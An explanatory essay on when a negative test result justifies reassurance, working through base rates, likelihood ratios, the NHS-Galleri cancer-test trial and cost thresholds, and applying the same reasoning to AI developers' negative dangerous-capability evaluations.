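# When a Negative Test Result Justifies Reassurance

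## What a negative result is and what reassurance means

A negative result is a test outcome below the threshold for calling a condition present. Doctors get negative results from screening programmes and laboratory tests, geneticists get them from risk scores, and AI developers now get them from evaluations of whether a model could do something dangerous. People commonly take such a result as a reason to relax. Whether they should depends on how likely the condition was before the test, how often the test misses it, and how much harm a missed case would do.

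An adult in a study by eMERGE (the Electronic Medical Records and Genomics network), a group of American clinical sites that studies genetic risk, might receive a report on nine conditions with "not at high risk" beside each one. For each condition that has a polygenic risk score, the researchers calculated her score by adding up many small genetic differences. They also checked her family history and a few single genes with large effects, and found nothing that met the threshold for high risk. eMERGE's *Risk Reports Explainer*, written for participants, warns that "not high risk" does not mean low risk, because factors outside the study could still raise her risk above average.

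On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a result of similar form in its *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos 5.1. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not cross a threshold it calls CB-2. A model would cross this threshold if it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic kept the extra restrictions on biological research that it had put on an earlier model.

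Neither result proves absence. Starting with a case where someone can count everything makes it easier to see how strongly each result suggests absence.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and suppose someone later finds out for certain which of them had the condition. Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000), in *False-negative results in screening programmes*, a review for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), set out the standard way to sort them, with the test result down the side and the truth across the top. With invented numbers it looks like this:

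| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test positive** | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| **Test negative** | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Six quantities come straight out of it:

| Quantity | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Probability of the condition before the test, in this group | 100/1,000 = 10% |
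| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the test flags | 80/100 = 80% |
| False-negative rate | Share of true cases that the test misses | 20/100 = 20% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the test correctly leaves unflagged | 810/900 = 90% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of negative results that are correct | 810/830 = 97.6% |
| Residual risk | Probability of the condition despite a negative result | 20/830 = 2.4% |

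Sensitivity, the false-negative rate and specificity are calculated down the columns, so they describe how the test performs among people whose true state is already known. A person with a negative result knows only which row she is in. Of the 830 people in that row, 20 have the condition, so her residual risk is 2.4%.

The false-negative rate and the residual risk are easy to confuse because the same twenty people stand on top of both fractions. Someone who hears that the test misses one case in five may conclude that she has a one-in-five chance of being ill, which is too gloomy by a factor of eight. The opposite mistake is probably worse. A clinic can truthfully advertise that 97.6% of its negative results are correct, and a customer may take this to mean that the test finds 97.6% of cases. Imagine a fake test that flags nobody at all. It would give 1,000 negatives, 900 of them correct,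 for a negative predictive value of 90% and a sensitivity of zero. The rarity of the condition does all the work there. (The negative likelihood ratio, which is the false-negative rate divided by specificity, strips the base rate out and leaves only what the test contributes.)

Moving the cut-off also changes the table. Petticrew and colleagues explain that a low cut-off misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, and a high one does the reverse. Suppose the laboratory above raises its cut-off to reduce false alarms, so that only 30 healthy people test positive instead of 90. It will also miss more cases, perhaps another 30. There are now 920 negatives, 50 of them wrong. The residual risk after a negative result is therefore 5.4%, more than twice what it was, even though the people and samples are the same.

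The table's truth columns are also hard to fill in. Most people who are screened test negative, and Petticrew and colleagues point out that following up all of them is difficult and costly. Researchers who rely on cancer registries or hospital records instead tend to find too few of the missed cases, so they overestimate the test's sensitivity.

Even with good records, auditors have to decide what counts as a miss. The review cites an audit from northern England of 167 breast cancers that appeared between two rounds of screening. In 26% of them, at least two assessors could find the cancer on the earlier X-ray film. Another 11% were of a kind that X-rays do not show, 46% had arisen since the screen, and the auditors could not classify the rest. Petticrew and colleagues also count the cancers that X-rays do not show as false negatives, though unavoidable ones. By their definition 37% of the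 cancers were misses, compared with 26% by the auditors' definition. The 46% were not misses by either definition, because those women's negative results were correct and their cancers developed later.

### Four kinds of test

The word "negative" covers at least four different situations, and the table fits some of them better than others.

A screening test is offered to people without symptoms. *NHS screening explained*, from the British government, compares it to a sieve: most people pass through, and those who remain are offered further investigation. A negative result means that a person has passed through and has a low chance of having the condition. The people who run the programme choose how fine the mesh is. Later tests catch many of the false positives among those left in the sieve, but nobody rechecks the people who passed through, so a missed case stays hidden until symptoms appear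 or the next round of screening. Smith (2022), in *Why screening doesn’t always work*, writes for Ireland's National Screening Service that cervical screening fails to prevent 30–35% of cancers even in well-run programmes. This figure can include failures other than missing something in a sample, so it is not the test's false-negative rate, but it gives an idea of how much illness can still occur under a programme considered worthwhile.

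Diagnostic tests are for people already suspected of having a disease because of a symptom or a positive screen. They are used to find out whether the person has it now, and a negative result means that the test did not find it. Laboratories and specialist bodies usually set the cut-off, though a doctor who knows the patient may investigate further despite a negative result. The British guidance *NHS and commercial health screening tests* says that screening tests "do not provide a diagnosis" and that anyone with symptoms should see a doctor instead. Screening and diagnosis may use identical equipment, but the disease is more common among people tested for diagnosis. If half of 1,000 patients have the disease, the test from the table will miss 100 who have it and correctly clear 450 who do not. The residual risk after a negative result is then 100/550, or 18%. A patient with a lump who takes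 comfort from a clear routine screen is relying on a risk figure for people without symptoms.

A risk score estimates the chance that a person will develop a disease, rather than detecting disease already present. The World Health Organization's definition of screening, quoted in HealthKnowledge's *Principles, methods, applications and organisation of screening*, covers risk factors as well as early disease, so a health service can use a score for screening. But a negative result from a score is less reassuring than one from a test for existing disease. The eMERGE researchers set a separate threshold for each condition, and a high polygenic score puts a participant in the top 2–10% of the population. If the threshold is the top 10%, someone who scores higher than 85% of people gets the same "not at high risk" result as someone at the very bottom. Nobody can classify results as true or false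 on the day of the test, because the illnesses may be decades away. A "false negative" here is a person below the threshold who later falls ill. This can happen without any error in the score, because one in twenty people with a 5% risk will develop the disease.

Capability evaluations are the newest of these and the least like the table. A capability evaluation is a set of tasks for judging whether an AI model can do something, in this case something dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such an evaluation should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, given what that actor already has. A model might help a novice without a laboratory too little to matter and still help a well-equipped team a great deal. The score also varies with the prompts, the tools, the time available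 and the user's skill. So a negative result means that the model fell short of a stated threshold, for a stated harm and actor, under the conditions the testers tried.

Whether a result is negative also depends on the level of capability being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of evaluations for "High" biological capability and another for "Critical", and a model can be positive on the first and negative on the second. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as positive for CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and negative for CB-2.

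In AI, the developer usually sets the cut-off, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. It can also change the cut-off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. This isn't necessarily a problem. Researchers at eMERGE also choose their own thresholds, but no product launch of theirs depends on the result.

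Some of these cut-offs are numerical. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On another test, which involves evading DNA-synthesis companies' checks, the model met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, where even "low concern" required all ten. Both bear on CB-1. For CB-2, the company made an overall judgment from expert ratings, a tabletop exercise and automated tasks. Its reasons for a negative included the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. That judgment may well be right, but it is hard to check from outside. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which goes through the public evidence, draws attention to the determination's dependence on human-intensive evaluations, and an outsider cannot simply rerun those. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz agreed with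 the same negative verdict on the successor model but complained that nobody outside could tell what higher number would have changed it.

A deeper problem is that the 1,000 models don't exist, so nobody can fill in the four cells by counting. The cells still make sense as probabilities, but someone has to estimate the base rate for CB-2 from how earlier models did and how much stronger the new one seems.

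### Three things people call reassurance

"Reassurance" can mean a belief that the condition is now less likely, an action such as skipping the follow-up or lifting the precaution, or a statement to others that all is well. Arguments about negative results often go wrong because one side defends the belief while the other attacks the action.

The woman with the 2.4% residual risk had a 10% risk before the test, so she is right to think the condition much less likely than she did. But if the disease is curable early and deadly late, and a harmless, cheap scan would show whether she has it, a 2.4% chance could easily justify the scan. The harm from missing a case matters as well as its probability, so she may reasonably feel better and still book the scan.

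If the clinic sends all 830 people a letter saying they don't have the disease, each letter is very probably true, but the clinic is certain to misinform twenty people. A letter giving the remaining risk and the symptoms to watch for would be accurate for everyone, though less pleasant to read.

How people receive their results can also matter. *Return of genome-informed risk-assessment results for common conditions* (2026) describes how the eMERGE network sent risk reports to 23,840 people, nearly 35% of whom had a high-risk result. Staff tried to talk one-on-one with those whose high risk came from a gene variant, a polygenic score or an integrated breast-cancer score. The roughly 15,500 people without a high-risk result received their results through an online portal, by secure email or by post. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it means nobody is there to explain the result that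 people can most easily read too much into.

Anthropic has kept safeguards in place even while judging that its models had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026, the company made that judgment about Claude Mythos 5 in its *System Card* (2026) for the model, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It made the same negative judgment on Mythos 5.1 and kept the expanded biological safeguards, and it did so again three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer can consistently think that a model probably falls short of a threshold and still keep the precautions, because they are a small burden compared with the harm that could follow if the judgment is wrong.

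Publishing a system card also communicates a conclusion to others, and evidence that justifies a cautious private belief may be too weak to justify a confident public statement. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint, arguing that in places the card's "reassurance outruns the evidence". It mainly criticises the company's "very low" rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour, not a capability threshold, and it does not claim that the model is unsafe. It objects to the card's wording, which is appropriate if the evidence supports only a weaker claim.

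People can be too reassured even by a correct negative result. Petticrew and colleagues use "false reassurance" to mean taking a negative result as protection against future disease, or believing the remaining risk is lower than it is. They stress that this can happen to anyone with a negative result. For example, a woman who had no cancer when she was screened might ignore a lump a year later because of that result, even though the test didn't cover later disease. British public health guidelines therefore advised telling women with a negative screen to keep reporting problems.

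Before taking reassurance from a negative result, people need to know how far it lowers the probability, how low the probability must be to justify standing down, and how well the miss rate has been measured. The table's 20% miss rate was an assumption. Screening programmes have to estimate theirs from incomplete follow-up. There is even less evidence for CB-2. Anthropic judged all of these Claude models to be below the threshold, so none can serve as a known positive case for checking whether the tests would detect one.

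## How far a negative result lowers the probability

A negative result on the laboratory test in the two-by-two table lowered one woman's risk from 10% to 2.4%, and lowered the risk of a patient with symptoms from 50% to 18%. Although the two drops differ in size, the result multiplied the odds by 0.22 in both cases. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a risk of 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

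### The odds calculation

The multiplier comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a negative result, the theorem gives one line for the chance that the condition is present and another for the chance that it is absent:

P(condition, given a negative) = P(negative, given the condition) × P(condition) ÷ P(negative)

P(no condition, given a negative) = P(negative, given no condition) × P(no condition) ÷ P(negative)

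Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels P(negative), which appears in both, and leaves a short formula:

odds after = odds before × (false-negative rate ÷ specificity)

The term in brackets is the negative likelihood ratio. For the test in the table, it is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or 0.22. Multiplying the woman's odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of 0.0247, or about 1 to 40. Dividing these new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability of 2.4%.

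If a test never missed a case, its negative likelihood ratio would be 0, and a negative result would rule the condition out. A ratio of 1 means negative results are as common among people with the condition as among those without it, so a negative result does not change the probability. In *Interpreting a covid-19 test result*, Watson, Whiting and Brush (2020) count a ratio of 0.1 as a very strong negative result and 0.3 as a moderate one.

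When a condition is rare, its odds and probability are almost the same number, so multiplying the risk by the likelihood ratio is accurate enough. A 1% risk, for example, falls to about 0.2%. This shortcut is badly wrong when the condition is likely. For an 80% risk it gives 18%, but the correct answer is 47%.

According to the doctors' mnemonic SnNout, a negative result (N) on a highly sensitive (Sn) test rules the disease out. *How to use imperfect tests for COVID‐19 (SARS‐CoV‐2) to make clinical decisions* describes this as a useful rule of thumb but points out that doctors usually need a more definite probability for the patient in front of them. The mnemonic also leaves out specificity. A machine that ignored the blood sample and printed "positive" at random, 95 times in 100, would flag 95% of ill people, which is excellent sensitivity, but also 95% of healthy people. Its negative likelihood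 ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.05, or 1, so a negative result would not change the probability of disease.

### A search that finds nothing

Suppose a woman has lost a ring and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in her bedroom. She searches thoroughly enough that she would find it nine times out of ten if it were there. In 100 such searches, the ring would be in the bedroom 50 times, and she would find it 45 times and miss it 5 times. The other 50 searches would fail because the ring is somewhere else. So 55 searches would fail, and in 5 of them the ring would be in the bedroom. If she doesn't find the ring, the chance that it is there falls from 50% to 5/55, or about 9%.

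For any starting probability *p* and any chance *d* of finding what is there, the same counting gives:

probability after an unsuccessful search = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the ring is there and she misses it. The bottom is the chance that she doesn't find a ring, whether or not it is there. This is the same odds formula with a specificity of 100%, because she can't find a ring that isn't there, so the negative likelihood ratio is 1 − *d*.

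| Chance of finding it if it is there | Start at 1% | Start at 10% | Start at 50% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 7.2% | 41% | 86% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

Suppose someone is 90% sure that the ring is in the bedroom, and her search would find it nine times in ten if it were there. If she doesn't find it, she should still think there is about a 50% chance that it is there. If the search had only a 30% chance of finding the ring, failing to find it would barely lower the probability, whatever her initial estimate.

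As the bedroom becomes less likely, the other places become more likely. If she had given the car a probability of 30% and the office 20%, those rise to 55% and 36%. Similarly, a negative result for one disease makes the other explanations of a symptom more likely, which is a reason to investigate them.

The formula assumes that she knows how good her search was. Suppose she can't remember whether she searched the room thoroughly (a 90% chance of finding the ring if it was there) or only glanced round it (10%), and thinks each equally likely. Her overall chance of finding the ring if it was there was then 50%, and the formula gives a 33% chance that it is still there. Averaging the separate answers for the two kinds of search, 9% and 47%, gives 28%, which is too low because failing to find the ring is itself some evidence that she only glanced. The same correction applies to any test whose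 miss rate nobody has measured, such as Anthropic's evaluations for CB-2.

### When the condition was already likely

In a guide for doctors written in the first months of the covid-19 pandemic, Watson and her co-authors assumed that the standard swab test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. They worked out what happens when 100 people, each with an 80% chance of infection, take it. Eighty of them have the virus, and the test misses 24. Of the 20 who don't have it, 19 test negative. That makes 43 negative results, 24 of them wrong, so a negative result lowers a person's chance of being infected from 80% to 56%.

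The negative likelihood ratio here is about 0.3, so a negative result cuts the odds of disease from 4 to 1 down to about 1.3 to 1. A positive result is far more informative. It multiplies the odds by 14, because the test seldom flags a healthy person.

Watson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented London doctor, aged 52, who has a cough and fever and tests negative on the second day of his illness. He feels well enough to work. Based on his symptoms, his job and how widespread the virus is in the city, they put his risk before the test at 90%, and the negative result lowers it only to 74%. They advise him to stay at home. They call the temptation to trust the laboratory result over everything else he knows "base-rate neglect".

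Their other invented patient is a 73-year-old woman with chronic lung disease and sudden breathlessness. She has no fever and no known contact with the virus. Her X-ray could indicate ordinary pneumonia, so they start with a 50% probability that she is infected. One negative test lowers that to 24%, and a second, from a new sample, lowers it to below 10%. She has the same kind of test as the doctor, but her final risk is much lower because her initial risk was lower and she was tested twice.

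A second negative result is as informative as the first only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. Two negatives would lower the doctor's probability of infection from 90% to 47% if the misses were independent. If the first swab missed the virus because it was in his lungs and not in his nose, the second will probably miss it too, and his probability of infection will stay much closer to the 74% that followed the first negative. The same problem applies to a run of clean results from AI tests.

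A systematic review cited in the guide put the miss rate between 2% and 29%. Watson and colleagues chose a sensitivity of 70%, at the pessimistic end of that range, because the review probably undercounted misses. It counted a miss only when a later swab came back positive, so it left out infected patients who never tested positive. In one study of patients' contacts, a first throat swab caught 92 of the 129 people who eventually tested positive, or 71%. In another study of 205 patients, throat swabs caught only 32%, nasal swabs 63%, and fluid washed from the lungs 93%. If specificity is 95% throughout, a patient with a 50% probability of infection drops to 7% after a negative lung sample but only to 42% after a negative throat swab, though the patient's notes might record either result as "covid test negative".

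The negative likelihood ratio can also change with who takes the test. Watson and colleagues warn that a test developed in hospitals, where many patients have the disease, may be less sensitive in general practice. So a ratio measured in one place may not hold in another, even though the base rate is not part of its formula. In *Interpreting a lateral flow SARS-CoV-2 antigen test*, Mytton, McCarthy and colleagues advised against using rapid home tests for people with symptoms, because a negative result could not rule out the infection.

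### Why a high predictive value can mean little

When a condition is rare, the negative predictive value can hide the difference between a useless test and a useful one. For a disease that affects one person in 1,000, the fake test that flags nobody would have a negative predictive value of 99.9%. A real test that catches half of the cases and has a specificity of 95% would have a negative predictive value of 99.95%. The two figures would look the same in an advertisement, but a negative result on the real test roughly halves the probability of disease, while a negative result on the fake test doesn't change it.

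A reader can avoid overrating a negative result by comparing the risk after the result with the risk before it, which here means comparing 0.05% with 0.1%. The chance of not having the condition was already 99.9% before the blood test, so a figure of 99.95% afterwards doesn't show that the test is nearly perfect.

### What "no signal" means in the NHS-Galleri trial

Galleri is a blood test for many cancers at once. It looks for DNA fragments with chemical marks typical of tumours and reports either no signal or a cancer signal with a predicted origin in the body. The manufacturer, GRAIL (2026), lists more than 50 types of cancer that the test screens for, many of which have no screening programme of their own.

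The NHS-Galleri trial, funded by GRAIL, tested Galleri in England's health service. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers invited about 1.5 million people and enrolled 142,250, aged 50 to 77, from eight regions. All of them gave blood and were due to return for two more samples a year apart. The laboratory tested the samples of a random half and stored those of the other half. Nurses contacted only people with a positive result and referred them for urgent investigation. Everyone else heard nothing, so nobody in the trial skipped a mammogram or ignored a lump because of a negative Galleri result. The researchers then used the national cancer registry to identify who developed cancer.

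In *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (2026), Neal, Dolly and colleagues report on 197,146 tests over three rounds. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year of the blood sample after 3,051 of these tests. The test had flagged 937 of these cases and missed 2,114, a sensitivity of 30.7%. Its specificity was 99.55%.

The negative predictive value was 98.92%, but a test that flagged nobody would have been right 98.45% of the time, because there were only 3,051 cancers in 197,146 tests (1.55%). A "no signal" result lowered a participant's risk of a cancer diagnosis within the year from about 1 in 65 to about 1 in 92 (2,114 in 195,345, or 1.08%). This is a reduction of about 30%, so most of the original risk remained.

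The results for the separate rounds show how the value of a negative result changed as the testing went on:

| Round | Risk of a cancer diagnosis within a year, all tested | Risk after "no signal" | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.60% | 1.02% | 0.63 |
| Second | 1.49% | 1.10% | 0.73 |
| Third | 1.54% | 1.14% | 0.74 |

The remaining risk was slightly higher after a third clear result than after the first. Neal and colleagues expected sensitivity to fall after the first round, because that round draws on a backlog of cancers that nobody had yet looked for and finds many of the ones that are easy to detect. Later rounds are left with newer cancers and those the test has already missed, which may be at an earlier stage or of a kind that is harder to detect.

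Sensitivity also varies widely between cancers. The test caught 32 of 36 cancers of the liver and bile duct but only 4 of 157 melanomas. The negative likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 0.1 for the liver group and 0.98 for melanoma, so a "no signal" result barely lowers the probability of melanoma. The liver group estimate rests on only 36 cases, and the researchers say that a negative result should not be used to rule out any particular cancer. For the 12 types they had selected in advance, which together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths, sensitivity was higher than the overall figure, at between 48% and 63% depending on the round. A third of the cancers the test missed were in the prostate, where many tumours grow slowly.

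People would most like to know the test's sensitivity at each stage, from stage I, when a tumour is small and local, to stage IV, when it has spread to distant organs. Neal and colleagues decline to calculate this because the registry records the stage at diagnosis, which may come months after the blood sample. A cancer that the test missed at stage II could therefore be recorded as a stage III miss. About 39% of the cancers that the test found were at stage I or II when doctors diagnosed them, compared with 67% of those it missed. This suggests that the test is worse at detecting early cancers, but it doesn't give a reliable miss rate for them.

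These sensitivities also depend on the one-year window. Some of the 2,114 cancers counted as missed may have developed after the test, and other cancers that were already present may not have been diagnosed until after the year ended. The 1.08% is therefore the chance of a diagnosis within a year, and the chance that a tumour was present on the day of the test could be higher or lower.

In the NHS-Galleri trial, the test missed more than two-thirds of cancers, but a reader could easily conclude that it finds most of them from the statement on the trial's public website that it "was good at detecting cancer". The statement has some support, since adding the test to the existing programmes found about four times as many cancers by screening, and slightly more than half of the positive results were correct.

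The misunderstanding matters more now that Galleri may reach a wider market. On 23 September 2026 an advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended approving it, by a narrow margin according to Vohnoutka's *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works*. WVIA's *FDA advisory panel recommends a first* (2026) reports that Phil Castle, who directs cancer prevention at the National Cancer Institute, warned the panel that the test could give people a false sense of security. The panel wanted the marketing to tell customers to keep up their other screening, and not to call Galleri an "early" detection tool. GRAIL states in its safety information that a no-signal result does not rule out cancer.

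### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

People often object to any use of negative results with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, the slogan is wrong whenever someone has run a test that could have found the condition. The argument from a negative result goes like this:

1. If the condition were present, the test would probably have come back positive.
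2. If the condition were absent, the test would probably have come back negative.
3. The test came back negative.
4. So the condition is less likely than it was before the test.

A negative result lowers the probability of a condition if it is less common among people with the condition than among people without it. The drop is large enough to matter when the test would probably have found the condition if it were present. Galleri would probably have missed a participant's cancer, so its negative results lower the risk only a little.

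Many people go further and conclude that the condition is probably absent. That conclusion also requires that the condition wasn't too likely before the test. The covid swab satisfies every premise on the list, but the London doctor still has a 74% chance of being infected after a negative swab. With a ratio of 0.32 (0.30 ÷ 0.95), a single negative swab brings the risk below one half only for people whose risk started below about 76%.

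If a positive result would raise the probability of disease, a negative result must lower it. This is because the risk before a test is an average of the risks after each possible result, weighted by how often each result occurs. In the Galleri trial, 0.91% of tests were positive, and a positive result raised the one-year risk of cancer from 1.55% to 52%. For the average to be 1.55%, the risk after the other 99.09% of tests had to be lower than 1.55%, and it was 1.08%. The fall after a negative result can be very small, because a large rise after a rare result needs only a small fall after a common one to balance it.

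The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" has respectable defenders, who use it to make a narrower point. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland made it the title of a short 1995 *BMJ* article objecting to how people read small clinical trials. When a trial finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments, researchers often call it negative and readers conclude that the treatments work equally well, even though the trial may have been too small to detect a worthwhile difference.

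A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and it corresponds to the sensitivity of a blood test. Suppose a trial has a 20% chance of detecting a worthwhile benefit, and a 2.5% chance of wrongly reporting one if the treatment does nothing. Its negative likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.975, or 0.82, so someone who thought the treatment had a 50% chance of working should still give it 45% after a negative result. That drop is evidence against the treatment, but Altman and Bland were right to criticize people who treat such a result as proof that a treatment is useless.

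The philosopher Elliott Sober assessed the slogan in a 2009 paper, *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and favours it more strongly the larger the ratio between the two probabilities. One of his examples is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species, which would support the view that the species share an ancestor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that palaeontologists would have a 1% chance of finding such a fossil if the species shared an ancestor and no chance if they didn't. The probability of not finding one would then be 99% if the species shared an ancestor and 100% if they didn't. Failing to find one therefore counts against a shared ancestor, but the ratio of 0.99 is too close to 1 for anyone to change their mind over it.

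If nobody has looked, the ratio is exactly 1 and the slogan is correct. People say "there is no evidence that" both when nobody has looked and when a thorough search has found nothing, and a listener often can't tell which they mean.

### The trial's own negative result

The main measure in NHS-Galleri was the number of people diagnosed at stage III or IV with one of the 12 lethal types of cancer. Annual Galleri testing did not reduce that number. Sasieni and colleagues counted 706 such people in the tested group and 688 in the other. The ratio of the two rates was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14), where 1 would mean no difference.

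Stage IV diagnoses, counted alone, fell from 397 to 342 (a ratio of 0.86, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.00), and the ratio fell from 0.91 in the first round to 0.74 in the third. But a rise in stage III cancers offset this decline. GRAIL's announcement led with the "substantial reduction" at stage IV. Sasieni and colleagues present the stage IV figures as descriptive and write only of the "possibility" of a benefit, because the trial's rules called for formal testing to stop once the main measure had failed.

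The failure on the main measure is evidence that the test doesn't reduce late-stage cancer if the trial would probably have detected such a reduction. The researchers chose the trial's size to give at least 90% power, and they projected a fall of about 20% under the scenario they thought most likely. Someone who gave even odds to a 20% fall and to no effect should therefore now give the fall a probability of about 9%, as with the ring in the bedroom. The lower end of the confidence interval is 0.92, so a 20% reduction over this period fits the data poorly, though an 8% reduction remains possible.

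Defenders of the test can fairly argue that the trial was too short. GRAIL expects that the untested group has undiagnosed cancers matching some of the stage III cancers the test found, and that the gap will narrow as these are diagnosed. Sasieni and colleagues consider this plausible. They also acknowledge that their original model, on which the 90% depended, projected a larger and quicker shift towards earlier stages than they observed. If the benefit takes five years to appear, a trial that followed people for a median of 17 months after their last round of testing had little chance of finding it. Some of the extra early cancers might also never have caused harm, and the present data can't separate the two explanations. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis with another 12 months of follow-up and later to compare deaths from cancer, although the trial was not large enough to measure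 these reliably.

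## How the cost of a missed case sets the bar

The woman with a negative laboratory result still has a 2.4% risk of disease, and she has to decide whether to book the scan anyway. The worse it would be to skip a scan she needs, compared with having one she doesn't, the lower the risk at which she should book it.

### The reassurance threshold

Call her remaining risk *r*. If she stands down, she suffers the cost of a miss with probability *r*. If she acts, she suffers the cost of needless action with probability 1 − *r*. Standing down therefore costs less on average when

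*r* × (cost of a miss) < (1 − *r*) × (cost of acting on a non-case)

Dividing both sides by the cost of acting on a non-case leaves only the ratio of the two costs, *L*:

*r* × *L* < 1 − *r*, or *r* < 1/(1 + *L*)

The limit 1/(1 + *L*) is the reassurance threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *L* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, it falls to 1%. The worse a miss is by comparison, the further a negative result must lower the probability of disease to justify reassurance.

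Counting people in the two-by-two table gives the same result. Of the 830 people with negative results, 810 are well and 20 are ill. Scanning all of them would mean 810 needless scans and 20 useful ones, or 40.5 needless scans for each useful one. The scan is worthwhile if missing a case is worse than 40.5 needless scans, so the woman only needs to know whether *L* is above or below 40.5.

### Which costs count

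The cost of a missed case includes only the harm that acting would have prevented. People easily overstate it by counting all the harm that the disease does. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic medical threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* is the harm of treating someone who doesn't, so *B*/*H* is the cost ratio *L*. If a disease is fatal and nothing helps, *B* is zero and the threshold is 100%. Treatment is then pointless however likely the disease is, though a patient might still want to know for other reasons.

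Suppose a disease kills 20% of untreated patients, and a treatment halves that figure but kills 1% of everyone who takes it, sick or well. Treatment raises a sick patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points minus 1, a net gain of 9, and lowers a healthy person's by 1. Missing a case therefore does 9 times as much harm as treating a healthy person, which puts the treatment threshold at a 10% probability of disease. Someone who counted all 20 points as the harm of a miss would set the threshold below 5% and treat many people who are better off without it.

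Patients may also weigh the harms differently. In the version Djulbegovic and colleagues propose, a patient who considers a death from treatment twice as bad as a death from the disease would have a threshold of 20%.

A different formula applies when the "condition" is a future illness that treatment is meant to prevent, as is usual with risk scores. The patient should take the treatment if her risk of the illness exceeds the harm from treatment divided by the share of illnesses it prevents. For example, if a drug seriously harms 1% of users and prevents half of heart attacks, and that harm is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking when her risk of a heart attack is above 2%.

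The harm from acting on a non-case includes everything that not acting would have avoided, such as radiation from a scan, a biopsy after a false alarm, lost wages, and worry. When an AI developer acts on a false alarm, the main harm is usually a delayed or restricted product.

### How good the test must be

The threshold and the base rate determine how informative a negative result has to be. Suppose the base rate is 10% and *L* is 99. The odds before the test are 1 to 9, and a negative result has to lower them to 1 to 99. The negative likelihood ratio must be at most 9/99, or 0.091. If the test has a specificity of 95%, its false-negative rate can be at most 0.091 × 0.95, or 8.6%, so it must detect at least about 91% of cases.

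One negative result from the laboratory test in the table, which has a ratio of 0.22, falls well short of the bar. Two negative results would be enough if the test's misses were independent, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05.

In general:

required negative likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (*L* × odds before the test)

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives this formula for tests in which people try to make an AI model produce something harmful. There *L* is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release 100 times as costly as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01. (The number of clean tests that this takes depends on how often an unsafe model would misbehave.)

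| Risk before the test | *L* = 9 | *L* = 99 | *L* = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No test needed | No test needed | 0.099 |
| 10% | No test needed | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

"No test needed" means that the risk is already at or below the threshold. At the same patient risk, the same test can be good enough for one decision and far too weak for another, so calling a negative result "reassuring" requires some idea of *L*.

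### When further testing is an option

So far the only choices have been to treat or not, but a doctor can often order another test first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease and showed that a test is worth doing only between them. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because the disease is so unlikely that false alarms would do more harm than the few true positives would do good. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing, because a negative result would still leave too much risk.

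Take the laboratory test again, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and suppose that it is free and harmless and that *L* is 99. For a patient whose risk is *p*:

- Testing is better than doing nothing if *p* × 0.80 × 99 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 0.10, which is true when *p* is above 0.13%.
- Testing is better than treating at once if (1 − *p*) × 0.90 is greater than *p* × 0.20 × 99, which is true when *p* is below 4.3%.

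The woman's risk before the blood test was 10%. If missing a case really is 99 times as bad as acting needlessly, she should have skipped the blood test and gone straight to the scan. A test that has its own risks or costs is worth doing over a narrower range of pre-test risks.

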